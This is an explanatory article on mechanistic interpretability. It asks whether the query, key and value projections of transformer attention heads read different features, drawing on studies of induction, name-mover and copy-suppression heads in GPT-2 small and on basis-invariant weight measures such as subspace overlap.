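# Do the query, key and value projections of an attention head read different features?

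## What queries, keys and values read

The transformer, the neural network design behind almost all current large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention heads carry information from one token to another. Each head has three learned matrices, the query, key and value projections, which all take the same kind of input: the vector that represents a token at that depth of the network. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head draws on, while values and a fourth matrix on the output side determine what it takes from them.

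The three projections share an input but have different functions, so they may respond to different properties of it. This matters for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. A full account of a head has to identify which properties of one token make it attend to another, which properties of the other token attract that attention, and what content then moves between them.

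### The residual stream and a single head

Much of the research on attention heads builds on the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At every token position, the network keeps a running sum called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding (its initial vector). Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding its output vector. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

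The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because the model would behave exactly the same if the stream were rotated and every matrix that touches it were rotated to match. Checking which columns of a query projection hold large numbers therefore doesn't show what it reads. The projections have to be compared by the directions or subspaces they read.

Most of the models that Elhage and colleagues trained had 12 heads of 64 dimensions each and a stream of 768. In a head of that size, with x for the stream vector at some position, the three projections give

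q = W_Q x, k = W_K x, v = W_V x

where each matrix has 64 rows and 768 columns and so turns 768 numbers into 64. Call the token that attends the destination, at position i, and the token it attends to the source, at position j. In a language model the source is either an earlier token or the destination itself. The head then works in four steps:

1. It scores each source by a dot product, s_ij = q_i · k_j / √64.
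2. It turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im), so that the weights for one destination are positive and add up to 1.
3. It averages the values with those weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
4. It multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, with 768 rows and 64 columns, and adds W_O r_i to the stream at the destination.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as do scores of 102, 101 and 100.

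Substituting the formulas for q and k into the dot product gives x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, so the query and key projections affect attention only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, the QK matrix. W_Q and W_K can change together without changing this product or any score, so comparing their entries one by one is meaningless. Similarly, the value projection affects the output only through W_O W_V, the OV matrix, which determines what the head copies from a token it attends to. Both products are 768 × 768, but their rank is at most 64 because the head's queries, keys and values have only 64 dimensions.

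The QK and OV matrices do separate jobs, which can cause errors. Elhage and colleagues found that in a model with one attention layer, a head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK matrix makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV matrix makes an attended "keep" promote both "mind" and "bay", regardless of which word is attending.

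The bottleneck also limits what each projection can read. W_Q responds only to the part of x that lies in the space spanned by its 64 rows, its read subspace, and the part in the other 704 dimensions adds nothing to the query. W_K and W_V each have a read subspace of the same size. Small read subspaces are normal, since head size in transformers is typically about 1/10 to 1/100 of stream size, according to Elhage and colleagues. The architecture doesn't force the three subspaces to coincide or to stay separate. In this example they could fit without overlapping, because together they would need only 192 of the 768 dimensions.

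### Features, superposition and sparse dictionaries

A subspace alone doesn't give an explanation in terms a person can name, so interpretability researchers mostly work with features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this token is a first name". They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) describes the evidence for such directions in trained models as strong. If f is the direction of a feature, then W_Q f is what that feature contributes to a query, and the length of W_Q f indicates how strongly the query projection reads it.

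Models appear to represent far more features than their streams have dimensions, a phenomenon called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using small networks trained on synthetic data. When each feature was active only rarely, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, with some interference between them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that language models must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. Researchers have extracted millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, orders of magnitude more than its stream has dimensions. *Representational Capacity* notes that so many directions can fit only if they are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to each other.

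The arrangement of the leftover angles is less settled. One view is that they are just interference, which a model would remove if it had enough dimensions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues instead that models align related features because the alignment encodes how the features relate. Its evidence covers a fairly small set of semantic features for which human ratings exist.

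Superposition changes what it can mean for a projection to read a feature. A random direction in 768 dimensions keeps on average one twelfth of its squared length, or about 29% of its length, inside any given 64-dimensional subspace, so every projection responds a little to almost every feature. It therefore makes sense to compare projections by their read profiles, which list how strongly each projection responds to each of many features. If related features point in somewhat similar directions, a projection that responds strongly to one will tend to respond strongly to the others. Two projections can then have similar profiles even though the model uses a different feature in each.

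To write down a read profile one needs a list of features. The standard tool is a sparse dictionary, a learned list of directions of which only a few are active on any token. A sparse autoencoder learns one by compressing and rebuilding the stream vector:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z holds the feature activations, the function σ keeps most of them at zero, and the columns of W_dec are the feature directions. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x. A transcoder has a similar form but learns to imitate part of the network. *Circuit Tracing* uses transcoders to imitate the multi-layer perceptrons, the layers that process each position separately.

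Dictionaries leave an error, since x̂ never quite equals x, and their feature labels may be unreliable. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, often using another language model to write the label. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call this evidence correlational, because such a label describes where a feature occurs but not what the model does with it.

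With a dictionary in hand, attention scores come apart into pieces. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replaced the stream vector at each end of the score with its sum of features and multiplied out. Apart from the division by √64, this gives

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b z_a(i) z_b(j) f_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K f_b + terms for bias and error

Each term pairs one feature at the destination with one feature at the source. A large positive term means that this pair of features helps make the head attend from i to j. The amount of attention also depends on the scores of the other sources, because the softmax normalizes across all sources.

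### A difference in features or a difference in position

An attention head computes the query from the destination token and the key and value from the source token, so it is easy to mistake a difference between the two tokens for a difference between two projections.

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est* ("The opposite of 'small' is"), which it completes with *grand*. In the heads that connect "small" to "large", they found features for "opposite" on the query side and features for "adjective" on the key side. Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made the model favour synonyms of *petit*, such as *faible*. Suppressing the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

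A head with identical query and key matrices could produce two such lists, because different features are present at the two tokens. The source is an adjective, and the destination is in a phrase where an opposite is expected. The lists therefore don't show that W_Q reads "opposite" and W_K reads "adjective". To show a difference between the projections, one has to feed both of them the same direction and test, for instance, how strongly W_K would respond to "opposite" if that feature were present at the source.

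Keys and values are easier to compare because both are computed from the same residual stream vector at the same token. If they respond to different features, a difference in position can't be the reason.

### What a projection can read, does read, and needs to read

The claim that the query and key projections read different features can be about weights, use or causal effect. A claim about weights concerns which directions each projection would respond to if they were present. A claim about use also depends on the text, because a projection may be sensitive to a direction that hardly ever occurs at the tokens where it matters. A claim about causal effect means that removing the feature from that projection's input alone would change the output, or at least the attention pattern.

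In one very small model, the query and value projections relied much more on the first layer's output than the key projection did. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained transformers on a simplified task in which two names appear, one of them twice, and the model must output the name that appears once. One version had two layers with a single head each. Its heads were as wide as its eight-dimensional residual stream, so each projection in the second layer was large enough to read every direction in the stream. Adhikari then subtracted the first layer's output from the input of one projection at a time. Accuracy dropped by about 100% for the query, 93% for the value and 27% for the key.

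So the three projections depended on the first layer to very different degrees, although they had the same capacity to read. The paper's abstract says the second layer works "primarily through query-key interactions", which is hard to reconcile with the figure for the value. Guessing between the two names would be right half the time, so when a model gets almost no answers right, the subtraction has pushed it towards the wrong name as well as removing information. The size of a drop is therefore an imperfect measure of how much a projection relied on what it lost.

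A projection can also respond strongly to a feature that has little effect on the head's output. When no source matches, heads sometimes attend to a default token whose value vector is small, as Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021. The key projection responds strongly to that token, which receives most of the attention, but the head moves almost nothing. A feature that adds equally to the score of every source also has no effect on the attention weights, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Visual separation is a poor guide to a feature's effect as well. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting heads, warn that a head's queries or keys can form neat clusters along directions that have no influence on the attention score.

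Weights are still informative. Liu and Deng used weights alone to pick out features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models (open models from Google and Meta) that should matter a lot to a head in the next layer, through either its queries or its keys. They then deleted each feature at a position where it was active and compared the change in attention with the change from deleting a control feature of matched size at the same position. The typical change was 43 to 2,161 times that of the control for query features and 9 to 37 times for key features. This is strong evidence for extreme cases, because the method selected the most specialised features and tested each on the text that activates it most. It is weaker evidence for ordinary features that a projection reads weakly. The experiment also measured attention, and a large change in attention need not mean a large change in the text the model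 produces.

Real models also depart from the formulas above in ways that affect any comparison. Most normalise the stream vector before the head reads it. Researchers can fold the fixed parts of that step into the three matrices, but not the scale factor, which varies from token to token. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys, but not values, by an angle that depends on position, so the effective QK matrix changes with the distance between the two tokens. In many recent models, several query heads share one key-value head, so one W_K and one W_V serve several W_Q matrices.

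## Known heads whose three projections read different features

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers worked out in some detail what a handful of attention heads do. Most of these heads belong to GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, or to smaller models without multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). These models are tiny by current standards, but their heads are useful here because we can say, at least roughly, what each projection reads.

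The table gives the usual account of four kinds of head, where A and B are any two tokens. The evidence is much stronger for some entries than for others.

| Kind of head | Query reads at the destination | Key reads at the source | Value reads at the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | this token is A | the previous token was A | this token is B |
| Duplicate-token | this token is A | this token is A | the position of this token (probably) |
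| Name-mover | which name occurred twice, and where | the name and its position (inferred) | which name this is |
| Copy-suppression | the next token will probably be A | this token is A | this token is A |

### Induction heads and duplicate-token heads

An induction head raises the probability that the sequence "A B … A" continues with B. For example, if a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the head makes "Potter" more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in the second layer of a two-layer model. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

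The mechanism takes two heads in different layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call the earlier one a previous-token head, because it copies information about each token to the position after it. Once it has run, the residual stream at B contains both B's own identity and the fact that the previous token was A. The induction head then works as follows:

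1. The query at the second A reads "this token is A".
2. The key at B reads "the previous token was A". This matches the query, so the head attends to B.
3. The value at B reads "this token is B", and the head's output raises the probability of B.

The head works only because its key and value projections read different features of the same residual stream vector. If the key projection read a token's own identity, the second "Harry" would match the first "Harry" instead of "Potter", and the head would predict another "Harry". If the value projection read the previous token's identity, the head would attend to "Potter" but copy "Harry", which gives the same wrong prediction.

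The query and the value both read the identity of the token at their own position, but the two positions are different.

The query and the key are a subtler pair, because both concern A. Let f_A be the direction for "this token is A". A's identity reaches B through the OV matrix of the previous-token head, which I can write as W_OV′, so at B it lies along W_OV′ f_A. Leaving out scaling, the match contributes

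f_Aᵀ W_QK W_OV′ f_A

to the score. The query projection has to respond to f_A and the key projection to W_OV′ f_A. These are different features with the same content, unless the earlier head happens to write A's identity back along its original direction.

The query and key of a duplicate-token head can read the same feature. The head attends from the second A to the first A, so both can read "this token is A". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified two such heads in GPT-2 small, 0.1 and 3.0 (layer and head, counting from zero). On sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once, both were among the three heads that attended most strongly from a token to its earlier copy.

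That result concerns behaviour, and Wang and colleagues left open whether the QK matrix matches token identities. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested this for head 3.0 with artificial queries and keys built from single vocabulary tokens. The head matched a token with itself much better when the query contained the token's own identity than when it contained a prediction of that token. So some heads have queries and keys that read the same feature.

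### Composition scores

An induction head depends on an earlier head through its keys. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, and they use the terms Q-composition and V-composition for dependence through queries and values. They measured all three from the weights alone. If W_OV′ again belongs to the earlier head and the other matrices to the later one, the scores are

Q-composition: ‖W_QKᵀ W_OV′‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV′‖)

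K-composition: ‖W_QK W_OV′‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV′‖)

V-composition: ‖W_OV W_OV′‖ / (‖W_OV‖ ‖W_OV′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A score is high if the earlier head writes to directions that the later projection reads strongly. W_Q and W_K enter the scores only through their product, so the problem with comparing their entries doesn't arise.

Unrelated matrices also score above zero. In a stream of 768 dimensions, two randomly oriented matrices score about 1/√768, or 0.036. Even two rank-64 matrices that line up perfectly and weight all their directions equally score only 1/√64, or 0.125. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes from each score. Most heads in their two-layer model composed much less than random matrices would, but the induction heads had clear K-composition with a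 previous-token head.

They first reported no other significant composition in that model, then found a bug in their code. The corrected scores still show the K-composition, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. By accident, the faulty code had computed something relevant to the comparison of projections:

‖W_V′ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O′‖

This score is high when the induction head's keys read what the previous-token head wrote, and its queries read the same features as the previous-token head's values. The induction heads scored very high, as expected if a token's own identity goes into both the earlier head's values and the later head's queries.

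Composition scores only show what a projection is able to read. Finding out what it relies on requires an intervention on the running model.

### Path patching and the name-mover heads

Wang and colleagues developed such an intervention, path patching, to study indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They measured success by the difference between the two names' logits, which are the scores the model gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. GPT-2 small favoured the correct name on 99.3% of prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

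Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, do most of the work of producing the name. These name-mover heads act at the last token of the prompt, where they attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and raise its probability. To find out which earlier heads affect their queries, Wang and colleagues took these steps for each candidate:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one with three unrelated names, and record the output of every head.
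2. Run the original prompt again with all heads held at their original outputs, except for the candidate, whose output comes from the altered prompt.
3. Record the queries that the name-mover heads would compute from this input.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only those queries with the recorded ones, and let the rest of the model respond.

If the logit difference drops, the name movers' queries depend on the candidate head. Holding the other heads fixed blocks any influence that passes through them, although influence through MLPs remains. The same procedure works for keys and values, so it can show what each of a head's three inputs depends on.

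Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect through the queries. When Wang and colleagues patched all four together, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". They called the four heads "S-inhibition heads" because the heads normally reduce attention to the subject, the name that occurs twice.

To see what the queries receive from these heads, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which the repeated name, its earlier position, or both were wrong. The logit difference started at 3.55. It fell to 1.77 when the names were swapped, to −0.99 when the positions were swapped, and to −3.16 when both were, which means that the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". A simple sum fits the results well:

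logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the swapped one, and t is 1 for the correct name, −1 for the swapped one and 0 for an unrelated name. The queries therefore carry more information about where the repeated name first appeared than about which name it was. The position seems to be relative, because lengthening the opening of the prompt barely changed the logit difference.

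The name movers' value projections read the identity of a name. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP and passed it through each name mover's OV matrix and then to the output. The name was among the five tokens the head promoted most more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

There is much less evidence about the keys. Wang and colleagues didn't patch them, reasoning that "Mary" comes too early in the prompt for its key to contain much about the task. But a position signal in the query can only shift attention between the two names if their keys differ by position. So the key projection probably reads both position and identity, while the value projection mainly has to read identity.

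Path patching found that other heads in the same circuit depend most strongly on earlier heads through other projections. For the induction heads, it identified two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, that matter through the keys, but no head with a significant effect through the queries. This is causal evidence for the difference between query and key described above. The lack of a significant query effect fits that difference because a token's own identity doesn't have to come from an earlier attention head. This pattern may not hold for every induction head, since Olsson and colleagues also describe a version in GPT-2 that relies on Q-composition.

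The S-inhibition heads depended on earlier heads mostly through their values, somewhat through their keys, and not significantly through their queries. At the second "John", their values appear to read the position of the first. Changing the position signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names but not the positions produced less than 8%.

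### Copy-suppression heads

Path patching also revealed two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the probability of the correct name. McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that its main role is to suppress copying. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and makes a second "love" less likely, which makes the correct answer, "war", more likely.

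The query reads a prediction of "love" at the position of "and". The key and value both read the identity of "love" where that word appears.

McDougall and colleagues tested this account on the weights. They used each vocabulary token's unembedding vector, the direction that raises that token's logit, as the query input. For the key input, they used the first MLP's output for each token, which GPT-2 small relies on more than the original embedding to identify tokens. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the query for a token scored highest with the key for the same token.

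The head doesn't simply match a token's identity with itself. McDougall and colleagues tested this because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might have produced the result just by matching similar vectors. When they reran the comparison with first-MLP outputs on both sides, which is close to the ideal test of feeding the same direction to both projections, the matching became much worse. The query projection might still respond to identity in some way that produces no match.

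On the output side, 84.70% of tokens were among the ten that the head suppressed most when it attended to them. On web text, the figure was 78.24% in cases where the head gave a source at least 10% of its attention.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from the head's direct output except copy suppression. They kept only the contributions from the 5% of source tokens that the model most strongly predicted at the destination, and only the part of each contribution that lowered the source token's own logit. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the output distribution.

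The query reads more than the predicted token. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed attention from the unembedding direction alone, they recovered only 25% of the effect. Adding the directions of related words, along with a fitted scale and offset for each token, raised this to 61%. On the indirect-object task, the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the correct name's unembedding direction contributed slightly more to the attention than the part along it. McDougall and colleagues don't know what the perpendicular part represents.

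The key also reads more than token identity. On text where the head matters most, reducing the key input to the token's first-MLP output cut attention by a median of 0.09, a large drop given the average attention of 0.21. "Predicted token" and "token identity" therefore each describe much, but not all, of what a projection reads.

### How training produces these patterns

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied how heads like these form in small attention-only transformers that learn to complete patterns. They proved that, under certain assumptions, each QK matrix stays within the span of a few simple building blocks during training if it starts there. Each block pairs something the query can read with something the key can read.

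In a two-layer model with one head per layer, the second head's QK matrix has 16 possible blocks. One matches the query token's own identity with the key token's own identity, as in a duplicate-token head. Another matches the query token's own identity with an identity that the first head has copied to the key token's position, as in an induction head. When Musat and colleagues trained such a model to predict the second token of a pair it had seen earlier in the sequence, the second head concentrated on the induction block. Symmetric matching, which the model could also have learned, doesn't find the token that comes next.

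In the full model, learning concentrated on 4 of 28 directions, counting those for the first head and the final output. Training restricted to these four closely reproduced the unrestricted dynamics. However, the theory assumes that heads write to subspaces at right angles to each other and to the original embeddings, so a token's own identity and its copied identity can't overlap, though they might in a real model. The result supports the pairing of features but doesn't show how far the read subspaces of W_Q and W_K overlap in practice.

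Whether the induction head appears early also depends on the data. The model can memorise that one token usually follows another, and it learns this shortcut first. The remaining training signal for the induction head then shrinks by a factor of about

r + (1 − r)v

where r is the share of rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and v is how often a common token has an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the induction head receives only 19% of the signal it would otherwise get. Tokens that recur in bursts within a sequence have the opposite effect and strengthen the signal.

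The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small is more elaborate than the task requires. Adhikari found that a model with one layer and two heads can solve a simplified version perfectly. Every prompt in that version has the same last token at the same position, so in a one-layer model the queries there are always the same and can't contain any information about which name occurred twice. One head promotes both names, the other mostly promotes the correct name and suppresses the wrong one, and the sum favours the right answer. The task therefore doesn't require queries that depend on the repeated name, as those of GPT-2 small's name movers do. However, the task was easier for Adhikari's model, with six names and only 60 possible prompts.

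### How typical these heads are

Wang and colleagues describe a circuit containing 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. They chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple, interpretable algorithm can solve it. They then singled out heads with strong effects and attention patterns that a person could describe. Heads selected this way can show that one head's projections may read different features, but not how common that is.

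The less prominent heads in the circuit have less clear roles. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Only four of the eight replacements they examined closely resembled name movers. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09 in the logit difference, so the circuit leaves out parts that can matter a lot.

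The task also limits what the account explains. The 99.3% figure comes from comparing only the two names in the prompt. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, probably because it used a stricter measure or different prompts. Explaining how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John" doesn't necessarily explain the failures in that paper.

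A head can also do different work on different text. Induction heads usually help predict the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, but in the indirect-object circuit other heads use their output as a position signal. Studies of known heads mostly focus on single tasks. The main exception is head 10.7, which McDougall and colleagues examined across general web text. That broader test also showed how much of the head's query the predicted token does not explain.

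## Comparing the three projections through their weights

Researchers chose the heads described so far because their behaviour was easy to explain. Weights allow a broader comparison, because every head has query, key and value matrices, and comparing them doesn't require choosing a task or text. But the obvious measures are unreliable. For example, the cosine between W_Q and W_K can differ greatly between two versions of a head that behave identically.

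### Overlap between read subspaces

The simplest reliable measure ignores how strongly a projection reads and compares only which directions it can read. Suppose the head has k dimensions and the stream has d. Let the columns of U_P be k perpendicular unit vectors that span the read subspace of one projection, and let U_R be the same for another projection. Then

overlap = ‖U_Pᵀ U_R‖² / k

where ‖·‖ is again the Frobenius norm. An overlap of 1 means that both projections read the same subspace. An overlap of 0 means that every direction one of them reads is perpendicular to every direction the other reads.

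The overlap is also the mean of the squared cosines of the k principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen.

In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) use the same quantity, without dividing by k, to compare different heads. They prefer it to composition scores because a few strong directions can dominate those scores, while the overlap counts all directions equally.

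They tested both measures on GPT-2 small by ranking 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. A pair ranked high if the later head could read much of what the earlier one writes. They then checked how well each ranking picked out 36 heads with known roles. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one roughly 0.25, since a quarter of the heads have known roles. The overlap scored 0.45 for queries, 0.45 for keys and 0.29 for values, compared with 0.23, 0.35 and 0.22 for composition scores. So the overlap gives some information about function for queries and keys, but not much for values, where three other similarity measures did better.

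The overlap is only informative for single heads. The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small have 768 query dimensions in total, as many as the residual stream has. If the layer's combined query and key matrices both have full rank, each can read every direction in the stream, so their overlap is 1 whatever the heads have learned.

### The chance level

Two unrelated subspaces also overlap. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average, and a k-dimensional subspace captures k/d of the vector's squared length on average. Each of the k columns of U_R contributes that much to ‖U_Pᵀ U_R‖², for an average total of k²/d. Dividing by k gives a chance level of k/d.

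For GPT-2 small, the chance level is 64/768, or 0.083. Yamagiwa and colleagues also studied two small models with 64-dimensional heads, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. Their residual streams have 1,024 and 896 dimensions, so the chance levels are 0.063 and 0.071.

A toy head shows why an overlap means little without its chance level. Suppose that the stream has four dimensions and the head two, and that

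- W_Q reads coordinates 1 and 2,
- W_K reads coordinates 2 and 3,
- W_V reads coordinates 3 and 4.

The query and key projections share one of their two directions, so their overlap is 0.5, which equals the chance level of 2/4. The query and value projections have an overlap of 0, which is below chance. In GPT-2 small, an overlap of 0.5 would be six times the chance level.

Yamagiwa and colleagues derived the variance around the chance level for random subspaces. Converted to the overlap defined here, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.17 for the toy head, but only 0.0017 for a head in GPT-2 small. So unrelated subspaces in GPT-2 small would almost always have an overlap between 0.080 and 0.087.

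This makes small departures from chance easy to detect and overrate. If two read subspaces in GPT-2 small shared exactly one direction and were otherwise random, their expected overlap would be about 0.096. That is nearly eight standard deviations above chance, even though 63 of the 64 directions would be unrelated.

The reverse mistake is also possible, because the one shared direction could be the most important to the head. Looking at the individual angles as well as their average helps catch this. For random subspaces of this size, random-matrix theory predicts a largest cosine of about 0.55, so a cosine close to 1 would stand out.

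### Internal basis freedom

The overlap doesn't measure how strongly a projection reads each direction, so a projection that reads one direction a thousand times more strongly than another gets the same score as one that reads both equally. Comparing the read strengths ‖W_Q f‖ and ‖W_K f‖ for many features f would account for this, but these strengths depend on an arbitrary choice.

The model uses queries and keys only through their dot products, so the coordinates inside the head have no fixed meaning. Take any invertible k × k matrix A. Replace W_Q with A W_Q and W_K with A⁻ᵀ W_K, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. For any two stream vectors x and y, the score is then

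(A W_Q x)ᵀ (A⁻ᵀ W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ W_K y = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

which is the same as before. As *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) points out, the same holds for heads with bias terms if the biases change along with the matrices. Everything the model computes after the scores stays the same too.

Replacing W_V with B W_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹ likewise leaves the OV matrix unchanged, where B is any invertible matrix, chosen independently of A. In a 64-dimensional head, A and B each contain 4,096 freely adjustable numbers. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that, for almost all weights, these changes and a reordering of the heads are the only ones that leave an attention layer's function intact. A measure meant to describe what a head does should therefore give the same result before and after such changes.

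This worked example, which doesn't come from a published paper, shows how badly a measure can fail this test. Suppose the stream and the head both have two dimensions, and W_Q and W_K are both the identity matrix. Each projection reads two features, one along each coordinate, with strength 1, so both read profiles are (1, 1) and the cosine between them is 1.

Now let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1. The new query matrix has diagonal entries 10 and 0.1, and the new key matrix has 0.1 and 10. The query profile is now (10, 0.1), the key profile is (0.1, 10), and their cosine is

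(10 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10) / (10² + 0.1²) = 2 / 100.01 ≈ 0.02

The head computes exactly the same scores as before, yet someone who looked only at the second version would conclude that its queries and keys read almost entirely different features.

Another common approach compares W_QᵀW_Q with W_KᵀW_K, two d × d matrices that record which directions each projection reads and how strongly. It does even worse here, as the cosine falls from 1 to 0.0002.

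The subspace overlap doesn't have this problem. The rows of A W_Q are combinations of the rows of W_Q, and because A is invertible, the two sets of rows span the same space.

| Measure | Does it survive a change of basis? |
|---|---|
| Overlap of read subspaces | Yes |
| Composition scores | Yes |
| Anything computed from the QK or OV matrix, such as a symmetry score | Yes |
| Cosine between the entries of W_Q and W_K | No |
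| Read strengths ‖W_Q f‖ and ‖W_K f‖ | No |
| Cosine between W_QᵀW_Q and W_KᵀW_K | No |

If A only rotates the internal coordinates, even the last three measures stay the same, because rotations preserve lengths and angles. Stretching the coordinates can change them. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, discourages uneven stretching and favours a balanced version of the head, in which W_Q W_Qᵀ equals W_K W_Kᵀ. Raw read strengths would be meaningful in a head close to that version, but it is necessary to check each head or convert it to the balanced version first.

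Liu and Deng multiplied each feature direction by the query and key matrices of every head in the next layer, and the lengths of the resulting vectors depend at least partly on the internal basis. The results of the deletion experiments described earlier don't depend on it, because those experiments measure changes in attention itself. The large effects of deletion suggest that raw strengths in trained models can still pick out important features, but they don't make the query strengths comparable with the key strengths.

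### Models with rotary position encoding

Rotary encoding leaves much less freedom to change the basis on the query and key side, but doesn't restrict the value side. It rotates the query and key dimensions in pairs, and a change of basis has to commute with these rotations to keep the scores the same. Tran and colleagues proved that the only matrices that do this rotate and rescale each pair separately. In a 64-dimensional head, this reduces the free numbers from 4,096 to 64.

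*GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this difference in a method for storing models with fewer bits per weight. The method looks for a basis in which the weights are easier to compress. It changes the basis of the values but leaves the queries and keys alone, because rotary encoding permits too few rotations of them to help.

Rotary encoding rules out the worked example in its original form, because the example's two dimensions form a single pair and A stretches them differently. But in a four-dimensional head, A can multiply the first pair by 10 and the second by 0.1. If both projections start as the identity, the cosine between their profiles again falls from 1 to 0.02, so raw read strengths are still not safe to compare.

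The simplest change, multiplying W_Q by a positive number and dividing W_K by the same number, leaves the attention scores unchanged with or without rotary encoding. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that it also rescales the gradients of the two matrices in opposite directions. Larger weights or gradients in W_Q therefore don't show that the queries matter more than the keys. The change doesn't affect cosines or rankings, because it preserves the shape of each profile.

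Measures that these changes don't affect can still be informative. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) derives one such measure, which describes how strongly a head's weights can interact with rotary encoding. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, its rank correlation with induction behaviour was between −0.55 and −0.74. But it describes the head as a whole and doesn't compare W_Q with W_K.

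### Read profiles that survive a change of basis

Without rotary encoding, W_Q alone cannot determine how strongly a head's queries read a feature. Any two full-rank query matrices with the same read subspace are related by some invertible A. A measure that is unaffected by A must give the same result for both matrices, so it can depend only on the subspace. Measuring strength therefore also requires the keys that the queries are compared with.

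The read strengths below do this. They follow from how a feature can affect the head's scores and output, but they are not an established measure.

Suppose that feature f becomes slightly stronger at the destination. The score of each source changes in proportion to fᵀW_Qᵀk, where k now stands for the source's key. Only differences between scores affect attention, so a suitable query strength is the standard deviation of this quantity across sources:

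query strength = √(fᵀ W_Qᵀ C_K W_Q f)

where C_K is the covariance of the keys, calculated after subtracting their mean. Ideally, this covariance comes from sources that the same destination can attend to, with the results averaged over many texts. Pooling keys from all texts would also count differences between texts, which the softmax never compares.

Now suppose that f becomes stronger at one source. Its score changes in proportion to qᵀW_K f, where q is the query of the destination. Here an effect that is the same for every query does matter, because it raises this source above its competitors. The key strength therefore uses the average of qqᵀ over many queries, written M_Q, without subtracting the mean:

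key strength = √(fᵀ W_Kᵀ M_Q W_K f)

For values, the natural choice is the length of what the head would write if it gave all its attention to a source containing f:

value strength = ‖W_O W_V f‖

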